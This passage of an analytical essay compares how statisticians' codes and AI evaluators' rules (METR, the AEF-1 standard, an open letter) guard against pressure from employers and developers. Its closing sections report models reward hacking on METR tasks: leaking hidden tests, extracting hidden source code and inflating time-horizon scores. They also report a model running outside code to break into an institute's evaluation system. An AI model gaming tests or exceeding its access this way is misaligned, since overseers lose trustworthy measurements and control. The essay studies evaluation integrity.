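Greece challenged the human rights ruling in June 2023 but withdrew the challenge in July, as Amstat News (2023) reported. The Greek Supreme Court later agreed to reopen the case and scheduled a hearing for September 2025. The court has since annulled the conviction, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026).

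Georgiou won, but it took 15 years. A junior statistician who watched the case could reasonably conclude that publishing honest figures is dangerous, even for someone with an international reputation and the support of several learned societies. In November 2026 James Cochran argued in Amstat News that institutions must protect integrity so that it doesn't require heroism. This is a fair criticism of any code that leaves the hardest decisions to one person and offers that person only moral support.

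### Argentina: replacing the statisticians

In early 2007 Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics office. She had resisted pressure from the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, to identify the shops that supplied the prices. INDEC had promised those shops confidentiality, and a politician who knew their names could pressure them too. For years afterwards the official inflation rate was far below estimates by private economists and some provincial statistics offices. The government fined several economists who published their own figures, including Bevacqua.

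Under the Declaration, statisticians should keep subjects' records confidential and should not misrepresent findings. These rules were clear enough that nobody had to weigh competing obligations, and Bevacqua followed them by refusing. The ISI's ethics board later intervened in Bevacqua's defence, and such support matters to a statistician whose own government is calling them dishonest.

But the code could not keep Bevacqua in the job, and the ISI had no means of disciplining those who produced the index afterwards. An employer who can replace a statistician with a more obliging one has little reason to worry about professional ethics, unless the replacement also stands to lose something. A hospital that dismisses a doctor for refusing to falsify records must find another doctor who will risk being struck off, but INDEC's managers did not need a statistician willing to take such a risk.

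Pressure from outside the profession had more effect, though it took a long time. Members of the International Monetary Fund must give it accurate data, and in February 2013 the Fund censured Argentina, its first censure of a member over inaccurate figures. Argentina introduced a new price index, but the index was thoroughly repaired only after a new president took office in December 2015. INDEC's new managers stopped publishing the index for some months while they rebuilt it, and the Fund lifted its censure in November 2016. An Argentine court has since convicted Moreno over the manipulation and given him a suspended sentence.

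INDEC's independence is still not secure. Its head, Marco Lavagna, resigned in February 2026 as the government postponed an updated price index. The dispute was about timing, not falsified prices, but the commentary on the Declaration lists delay as one way employers interfere with statistics.

### The United States: a lawful dismissal

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and reduced its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Donald Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said, without giving evidence, that the numbers were rigged.

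Such revisions are routine because some employers answer the bureau's survey late, and the bureau updates its estimates when their replies arrive. The July revision was unusually large, which is a good reason to ask questions about the survey but is not evidence of fraud. Commissioners do not compile the monthly estimates. The American Statistical Association objected to the dismissal, as did former commissioners, including William Beach, whom Trump had appointed in his first term.

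These critics could use professional standards to explain what was wrong. Under the association's 1999 guidelines, statisticians were already supposed to correct published errors promptly and publicly and to report the limits of their data. Revising an estimate when better information comes in follows the spirit of those guidelines, so the president had punished the head of an agency for something good practice requires. The bureau's published procedures also let outsiders check that the July revision had followed the usual steps.

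None of this gave McEntarfer a way to contest her dismissal. Under the statute, a commissioner serves for four years "unless sooner removed", and Trump did not have to prove misconduct. A court could compare Georgiou's conduct with a rule about who decides, whereas McEntarfer faced no charge and had no tribunal in which to rely on a professional code.

The dismissal stood. Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, a harsh critic of the bureau and an economist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The White House withdrew that nomination in September 2025, after economists of various political views had questioned his qualifications. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau. Professional opinion may have influenced the choice of McEntarfer's successor, though senators' doubts probably mattered more. The lasting damage could be hard to see, because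 a future commissioner with bad news to publish will know what happened to McEntarfer and can be influenced by it without anyone making a threat.

All three cases are famous because something went badly wrong. When a statistician shows an employer a code and the employer backs down, usually nobody hears about it, so the public record probably makes codes look weaker than they are. It is still reasonable to judge a code for evaluators partly by the bad cases, since that is when people most need it.

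### Britain puts a code into law

British law binds the organisation that produces the statistics. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created a Statistics Board, now the UK Statistics Authority, and required it to write a code of practice. The board assesses official statistics against the code and designates those that comply as "National Statistics". Their producer must then by law keep complying with the code, and the board must reassess the statistics from time to time.

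The drafters had to change the existing code to make this possible. Britain already had a code for government statistics, and a watchdog called the Statistics Commission tried to secure compliance with it. The outgoing commission's *Proposals for a Code of Practice for Official Statistics* (2007) said a statutory version should be shorter and "more imperative in style", so that an organisation could tell whether it was complying and an independent assessor could check. It also said the code should apply to ministers and senior managers as well as statisticians. Lord Davies, a government minister, told the House of Lords that the duty would cover everyone in a department who played a role in the process, including press officers.

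One proposed rule forbade anyone to comment on new statistics before their release. The Commission meant this to cover quiet briefings to journalists, even speculative ones that didn't mention a figure. An assessor can apply the rule without having to define integrity, by checking whether anybody in the department talked to the press about the statistics before publication. The Declaration's advice to announce publication dates in advance has a similar purpose, but a statistician has to persuade the minister to agree to it.

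The Commission's draft preamble accepted that there would "often be a need for interpretation and professional judgement", and the Commission allowed exemptions from the detailed practices, though not from the principles. Whereas the Declaration asks only for deliberation, the Commission would require an organisation seeking an exemption to make its case in writing to the National Statistician, the government's chief statistical adviser. The board would report to Parliament every exemption it agreed.

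This answers a good part of the objection that a code built on judgement can't be enforced. A regulator can require people to ask first, give their reasons and accept publicity, without prescribing the right answer. Someone who made an exception in secret would be in breach even if the exception was defensible. The procedure suits decisions that can wait for a reply, as most decisions about publication can, better than it suits emergencies.

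Parliament kept rules about who may see finished statistics before publication out of the code and left them to ministers. The Commission also pointed out that its draft code was for departments and agencies, and suggested that the board might want to add guidance on individuals' ethical standards. Under the British system, a finding that a department had broken the code could therefore reveal little about what an individual statistician should have done.

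The regulator's sanctions are mild, but it does use them. In January 2014 the Statistics Authority removed the National Statistics designation from the police-recorded crime figures for England and Wales, because of evidence that police forces were not recording crimes reliably. The figures still appeared, but without the label, so readers knew to be careful with them. The Authority didn't have to show that any particular officer had cheated, whereas a disciplinary panel would have needed a named defendant and proof of fault, and might have spent years on one police force.

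The Authority also criticises politicians by name. In September 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, wrote to the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, that Johnson's claim about Britain's payments to the European Union was a "clear misuse of official statistics". Johnson rejected the criticism and stayed in office. The Authority cannot dismiss a minister, but it can correct the record publicly, so the statisticians who compiled the figures don't have to risk their jobs to do it.

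### What a code needs beside it

A code is worth having even without a tribunal to enforce it. It helps in negotiating terms before a project begins, and it helps colleagues elsewhere recognise an attack on honest work. The Greek case suggests that it helps those colleagues most when it contains specific rules about who decides.

Stopping a determined employer also requires someone outside its control who can inspect the work and publish a finding, as the British regulator can. The code must be tied to law or to something the employer wants, such as an official label or good standing at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Georgiou's defence grew stronger once it rested on European law as well as professional opinion, and the IMF could put pressure on Argentina in a way that the ISI could not.

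People who refuse improper requests need separate protection, and statistics has done worst at providing it. Bevacqua lost her job, Georgiou spent 15 years in court and McEntarfer was dismissed within hours. Britain's arrangements would have exposed a false index or a politician's misuse of the figures, but a regulator that takes a label off a statistic does not protect the statistician's job. Employment law, a fixed term with removal only for stated causes, or a legal fund would do more for the statistician than another principle in the code.

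## What pressures do AI evaluators face, and what do their own rules say about them?

Argentina's government could remove Graciela Bevacqua from the statistics office, but she went on publishing inflation figures because prices were still public. An AI evaluator who falls out with a developer can't do the same, because the unreleased models, the training records and the employees who can explain them are all inside the company. Evaluators also have financial and career ties to developers, and a developer may read a report and cut parts of it before publication. Evaluators have begun to write rules about these pressures.

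### Rules that evaluators wrote for themselves

On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, a network of twelve organisations, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed to the standard, which covers independence, access and transparency. Two of the organisations that now work inside developers' offices therefore helped produce the rules by which readers may judge them. Professional codes usually begin with members of the profession writing their own rules, as statisticians did with the Declaration.

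Unlike the Declaration, which applies to a person, AEF-1 applies to a piece of work. Its conditions are either true or false of a finished evaluation. One is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator answers a checklist and can publish the answers with the report, as METR did with its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. An outsider who knows the facts can then point to a wrong answer, which is much easier than showing that a statistician failed to deliberate.

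Evaluators adopt the standard by choice. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, were among the first. Developers are bound by it only if they accept the same terms in a contract, although several of the conditions depend on what they do. An evaluator can't honestly claim that an evaluation meets the standard if it fails a condition, and would be embarrassed if caught giving a false answer. The Forum apparently sees stronger enforcement as future work, since in its open letter of 18 September 2026 it asks for such conditions to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

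That letter is about embedded evaluators and is addressed to the developers. It sets five minimum conditions, and more than 200 people have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They signed in a personal capacity, so the letter does not commit even their own organisations. Still, the letter is a request to the employer, which the Declaration could not be.

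Joe Bak-Coleman, a scientist who studies collective behaviour, thinks these rules give evaluators an appearance of independence they have not earned. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), published on 28 November, Bak-Coleman argued that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluation groups, and that staff move freely among all three. People involved with the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman read it and published a harsher piece, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), on 3 December, complaining that the standard runs to about 19 pages and cites 39 works, nearly all of them about AI, while ignoring the large literature on conflicts of interest. The objection to its length is weak, but the one about the missing literature is better, because medical journals have spent decades learning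 how industry money affects research.

The second critique opens with a hypothetical case. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group that his father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

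Section 2.4 of the standard also has a general condition, that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job offer from the company under test is obviously such a conflict, so an honest evaluator would have to disclose it. But people are bad at noticing their own conflicts, and a checklist is supposed to help by listing the awkward ones explicitly.

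### Access that the developer can refuse next time

Access can affect a result even when the developer threatens no one. Evaluators know they will want access again, so they may choose a milder adjective or leave out a test they expect to go badly. Selection can also soften results, even if every evaluator is honest and none changes what it writes. Suppose a developer tries four groups and renews its contracts with the two it found easiest to deal with. After a few rounds, the remaining evaluators will be gentler than the ones it started with.

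At least one person at the edge of the field has faced outright retaliation for testing a model. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, tested the image generator Midjourney and found that it reproduced copyrighted characters. Midjourney banned Southen's account and then the replacement accounts, according to an article by Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. Southen was a paying customer with no agreement protecting the testing, so the case resembles public red-teaming more than an embedded assessment.

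The formal evaluators depend on developers even more. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023 and labels 12 of them as partnerships, including every report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three without company involvement all cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish the weights for anyone to run. METR sometimes tests models on its own after release, but no outside evaluator can do that with a model that a company uses only internally.

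Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address how the prospect of future access influences current work. This is true at least of disclosure. If the checklist asked evaluators whether they hoped for more access from the same developer, nearly all would say yes, so the answer would not help readers tell reliable reports from unreliable ones. The open letter goes further in its fourth condition, under which developers should protect evaluators from retaliation for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, including through protection from retaliatory lawsuits and continued funding after bad news. But a developer can decline to renew an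 agreement without giving a reason, and retaliation would then be hard to prove.

Longer agreements would make this harder to do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes that access programmes put the terms, duration and renewal of access in writing, share them with participants and make them last several years. The paper considers Kenya's part in a joint exercise on AI agents, in a network of mostly high-income members. Kenya had access through the exercise, and the public record doesn't show how long that access would last or how Kenya could renew it. The paper therefore treats independence as depending on the access arrangement as well as the evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly recommends that both sides agree on access to systems, information and staff before a review begins, so that the developer can't restrict it when the evaluator wants to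 follow up a worrying finding.

Both proposals leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes that a neutral federal body assign auditors instead.

Developers have some reason to tolerate criticism from outside evaluators, because they want them partly for credibility. A company that stopped working with METR after a critical report would attract more attention than the report did. The risk of such publicity protects a well-known organisation much better than a new one.

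### Too little time and too little information

A short test tends to make a model look safer than it is, because a model that fails a dangerous task might have succeeded if the evaluator had had another week to find the right instructions and tools.

METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. It warned that this was a relatively short time, that it had given the model only simple software for using tools, and that more effort would probably bring out better performance. The *Financial Times* reported the same month that OpenAI had given some testers only days, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true of tests a computer can score, but it is less convincing for expert red-teaming, where a person has to think of the next attack.

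Lack of information is a different problem, because it can lead evaluators to test the wrong thing or misread a result. METR's first pilots, with GPT-4 and Claude, show how little information evaluators once had. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says nobody should regard METR as having "audited" either model. METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect the decision to release.

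By autumn 2026 METR could see much more. In an August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. By METR's calculation, one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but only someone with the private report could see how close the estimate was to two.

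Under the letter's fifth condition, developers should give embedded evaluators the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable work, and let them talk candidly to staff one to one. The only exceptions are to protect data that belongs to customers and other third parties. OpenAI's November pilot fell well short of this condition.

None of the five conditions sets a minimum number of evaluators or, strangely, a minimum period for testing, so a developer could grant three people perfect access for a fortnight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) does warn that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Gyges also considers METR too small to check Anthropic.

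Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) answers part of this criticism. The company announced in October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also brought in SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so METR is not expected to cover everything. But more access has limits. After seeing Anthropic's internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up research, METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it.

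### Money from developers and donors

Money can distort a result through a bribe, but evaluators are more likely to face a funder who sets the questions, sees the answers early or prefers not to be named in the acknowledgements. All three came up in a dispute about FrontierMath in January 2025.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of several hundred new and very hard mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only around then, in a revised version of its paper.

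A January post on the discussion site LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. Its contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's role until about the time of o3's launch. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed only verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI would not see.

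Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. The released version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different selection of problems, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. These explanations are reasonable, but readers in December had no reason to look for any, because they did not know that the company announcing the score had paid for the test and held the answers.

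AEF-1 came out almost a year later. The arrangement would have failed AEF-1's condition on disclosure, which the contract forbade. It is less clear that OpenAI had "organizational or financial control" over Epoch, which had other work and other funders. The open letter fits the case better because it calls for openness about the broader terms of an evaluation and for limits on non-disclosure agreements. Neither set of rules was written for quite this situation, in which Epoch built the test and OpenAI ran it.

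METR has stricter rules about money. It is funded mostly by donations, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations made or directed by frontier companies' employees. It takes no payment for its evaluations. The letter is less strict. It bars only payments that depend on the findings, much as the Declaration does, and any "other significant commercial business" with the developer.

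METR uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies, in the form of tokens, the units in which developers charge for a model's use. It needs them for its own research as well as for evaluations. Tokens can't pay salaries, but losing them would affect a group that plans its research around them.

Accenture may not meet the letter's test. In December 2025, it and Anthropic set up a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, so it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. Anthropic itself requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it. Given Accenture's size, it is arguable whether it depends on Anthropic, but "significant commercial business" describes the relationship well.

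Bak-Coleman is mainly concerned about the people who fund the evaluators' funders. METR's list of supporters, for example, includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, and funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt also invested in it. If they kept those stakes, they would gain from a report that reassured Anthropic's customers and investors.

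According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 lets donors hold such stakes without disclosure. The general condition in section 2.4 might cover them if an evaluator considers a donor's investments relevant to the evaluation, but two honest evaluators could easily disagree about that. The open letter rules out ownership and governance by developers but does not mention donors' investments. The texts therefore do seem to leave the gap Bak-Coleman describes. METR publishes its donors' names, so a determined reader can trace the connection, as Bak-Coleman did for the Forum's members.

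Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. This helps because the donor no longer gets richer when the company does, but the charity still has more to give away, and evaluators may receive some of that money. Bak-Coleman compares the arrangement to an oil company's investors paying for a group called "Cleaner Futures" and asks whether anyone would consider that group independent.

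The comparison assumes that donors want good news about the companies they own. Tallinn has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. A donor like that could equally make an evaluator too alarmist, which is roughly what critics of effective altruism suspect. The two possible biases don't cancel out in any particular report, and readers need to know about the donor either way.

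A developer's rivals may also influence its evaluators. The condition in section 2.2 of AEF-1 covers control by the developer under test, so Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaching it, though the evaluator would have to disclose any stake Anthropic held. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, an OpenAI assessor in which Anthropic invested in April 2025, but acknowledges that nothing public suggests Anthropic controls it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write treatment guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. The Forum's letter closes much of this gap for embedded evaluators by saying that no frontier AI company, including a rival, should own or govern them, though it would probably still allow a minority stake like Anthropic's.

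Funding with fewer conflicts of interest is hard to find. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead. An evaluator that turns away every donor with a stake in AI may have too few staff to carry out evaluations.

### Staff who move between evaluators and developers

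Developers pay very well and employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, so evaluators hire from developers and lose staff to them. A former employee may go easy on old friends or still own shares in the company, while someone who hopes for a job there may not want to annoy a future boss. This movement of staff also has benefits, because a person who has worked on a company's safeguards knows where they are weak.

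AEF-1 asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman objects that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. On the wording of the question the objection is plainly correct, and Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the assessment that METR published in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No".
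- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.

None of this shows that anyone biased a finding. In the first example, METR went further than the checklist required and disclosed the job talks in the report itself, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them. The general condition on disclosure worked even though the specific question failed. Cunningham's case also shows that an evaluator is not always sympathetic to a past employer. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research was turning into advocacy for the company. A reader might expect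 that background to produce too much severity, or none at all, but would want to know about it.

Scientific journals solved this problem long ago by asking about the recent past. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The Forum could easily rewrite its question to do the same. Disclosure probably isn't enough for job negotiations, since an evaluator can usually either wait a few weeks before talking to a recruiter or step back from the assessment.

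Rules about ties among family and friends are harder to write. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 as too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and in the invented example the brother's shares pass to his sister. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people whose books they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

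METR's policy has a sensible test for possible conflicts of interest. Staff write down the full details and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. The weakness is that METR's own staff decide what this person would think, and the people around them may consider the ties normal because such ties are common in a small field. A rule as strict as the one for accountants would now disqualify a good share of the competent evaluators, so for some years the realistic choice is whether evaluators with ties disclose them.

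### When the developer reads the report first

Developers have good reasons to check a report before it comes out, but their changes can mislead readers without adding anything false. If a developer removes the evidence for an alarming conclusion and leaves the evidence for a comforting one, the alarming conclusion will look poorly supported. Evaluators may also weaken a paragraph in the first draft if they expect a long argument over it.

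METR ran its 2023 pilots entirely under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. By August 2025 it could publish a detailed report on GPT-5, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR disclosed this requirement in the report and said that it had not applied to any of METR's other published reports.

The terms for Anthropic in autumn 2026 were better. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice of this kind. METR could give its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to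 remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Anthropic did not use its powers to prevent disagreement. On the same day, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

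The open letter permits redaction only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's stated reason probably fits under intellectual property, and arguably under public safety too, if faster rivals would make the race more dangerous. But Anthropic's contractual right to remove anything non-public is much broader than the letter permits. The letter also calls for prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board, which matters most when much is missing from the public version.

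Brinsa complains, fairly, that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. Readers therefore can't check the argument themselves and have to trust its author, so METR's donors, friendships and job talks matter much more than they would in an ordinary scientific paper. The rules treat redaction and conflicts of interest separately, but a reader of a heavily redacted report has to consider them together.

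Developers can also interfere before there is a report to review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the work's independence. For instance, an evaluator who keeps all notes on a company laptop may have no copy to consult if a dispute arises after the laptop is returned.

### How common is the pressure?

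We know about these cases because somebody disclosed them or complained, so we can't tell from them how often evaluators give in to pressure privately. Surveys of the field are scarce. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, surveyed 152 people connected with algorithmic auditing. Its questions were mainly about how auditors worked and what regulation they wanted, and most of the auditors examined systems such as hiring software, so the results provide little evidence about pressure on people who test frontier models.

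The closest comparison is with programme evaluators, who judge whether a school scheme or a health campaign works, usually for the organisation that pays for it. Michael Morris and Brenda Clark surveyed members of the American Evaluation Association and published the results in the *American Journal of Evaluation* in 2013. Of more than 900 respondents, 42 per cent said that someone had pressed them to misrepresent their findings, and most of these had been pressed more than once. The pressure usually came from whoever had commissioned the evaluation and was usually meant to make the programme look better than the evaluator thought it was.

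The figure may be too high, because members who had experienced pressure had more reason to reply, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as pressure. A client who asks for a more positive summary, for example, may only want to be fair to the staff. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. Very few of the American biostatisticians reported being asked to falsify statistical significance, but this is a far narrower category than misrepresentation.

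AI evaluators, like programme evaluators, often do work arranged by the organisation they are evaluating. But METR and Transluce take no fee from that organisation, though they need its permission to see anything. It would be a mistake to apply the 42 per cent figure to AI evaluators. Researchers could survey them directly, but would find it hard to protect the respondents. There are so few embedded teams that the developer might work out who had complained from a description of the incident, even with the names removed.

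## Which of the declaration's clauses fit AI evaluation, and which do not?

The Declaration's clauses on contracts, methods and accuracy suit AI evaluators almost unchanged, and the better evaluation reports of 2026 already follow them in part. Its clauses on openness need rewriting, because publishing a test can ruin it and few colleagues can get access to an unreleased model. The clauses on subjects mostly do not fit, because the committee wrote them to protect people who answer surveys, and it is not obvious who the equivalent people are when an evaluator tests a company's model.

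### Settling control before the results exist

Under clauses 1.2 and 2.1, statisticians should agree in advance who controls the work and what each side owes the other. METR did only part of this before it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an "informal understanding" that these staff would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone (METR, 2026). METR says their review did not lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

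The understanding held, but METR's findings were fairly reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to use its right. An evaluator who followed the committee's advice would write the understanding into the contract, where it would still bind the developer after an alarming result. Under the other half of clause 2.1, reports should specify the statistician's role where appropriate. METR did follow this half by explaining the arrangement in the report.

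AI evaluators also have to settle technical questions in advance, such as which version of the model they will test, whether they can read its reasoning and how they will score it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from ten governments' testing bodies, advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start. If evaluators need to adjust a test as they go to get a model's best performance, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

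*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar rule for reports on chemical and biological tests. A report should state which results would have shown that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, what evidence would prove the report's conclusions wrong, and whether anyone registered those conditions in advance.

It is safer for a contract to let the evaluator publish everything except certain named kinds of information than to list the findings it may publish, because no one can foresee every finding. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that no model could solve because the institute had set it up wrongly. The model being tested kept trying, and at one point it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation system. This set off a security alert but did no damage.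 A list of publishable findings would probably not have included this one.

### Methods that mislead

Clause 1.3 forbids statisticians from helping to select methods designed to produce misleading results. An AI evaluator can produce such results even if every question is fair, because scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes. Scores also depend on how much computing the evaluator allows.

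OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives an example from the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still improving at the highest budget.

OpenAI recommends a different set-up for each kind of claim. An evaluator measuring the most a model can do should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user could reasonably be expected to use. A comparison between models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. A test of safeguards should include the strongest attack that the expected adversary could credibly make. A small budget may therefore be fair in a comparison but badly misleading as evidence that a model can't do something dangerous. If performance is still improving when the budget runs out,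 the report should call the result a lower bound.

Developers want high scores when they advertise a model and low scores when they argue that it is safe to release. McCaslin and colleagues warn about reports that cover only models with their safeguards switched on, because a model may be much more dangerous once somebody bypasses those safeguards.

Refusals can have the same effect. According to SecureBio, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions on two biology tests but did very well on the rest. Marking every refusal as a wrong answer would understate these models' ability. SecureBio reports scores corrected for refusals.

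OpenAI also asks evaluators to test its models at least once through Codex, its own coding tool. Codex probably produces higher scores on dangerous tasks than a simpler harness would, so the request is hard to explain as an attempt to hide risk, though it is reasonable to be wary when a developer recommends its own product as the measuring instrument. Clause 2.2, under which statisticians give the funder or employer an impartial assessment of the alternative methods, fits this situation well. An evaluator could follow it by running Codex alongside another harness and reporting both results.

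Clause 1.3 is hard to enforce because a panel would have to prove that someone designed a method to mislead. A code for evaluators could instead require every report to state whether performance had levelled off, whether the safeguards were on and how the evaluators counted refusals. A panel could check for those statements without having to prove intent.

### Candour about accuracy

Under clause 3.1, statisticians should not exaggerate the accuracy or explanatory power of their data. AI evaluators need this rule at least as much, since models now cheat on tests and often recognise when they are being tested.

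METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first estimates how long each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to do it. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

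1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, and METR reports *h* as the 50 per cent time horizon.

METR's estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, depended on which successes METR counted. According to OpenAI's May guidance, the first-pass results would have given about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model scores well through a shortcut that does not show the ability being measured. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have thought GPT-5.4 could handle tasks about twice as long as the evidence supported.

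Cheating damaged the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol even more. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR published three estimates.

| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
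|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

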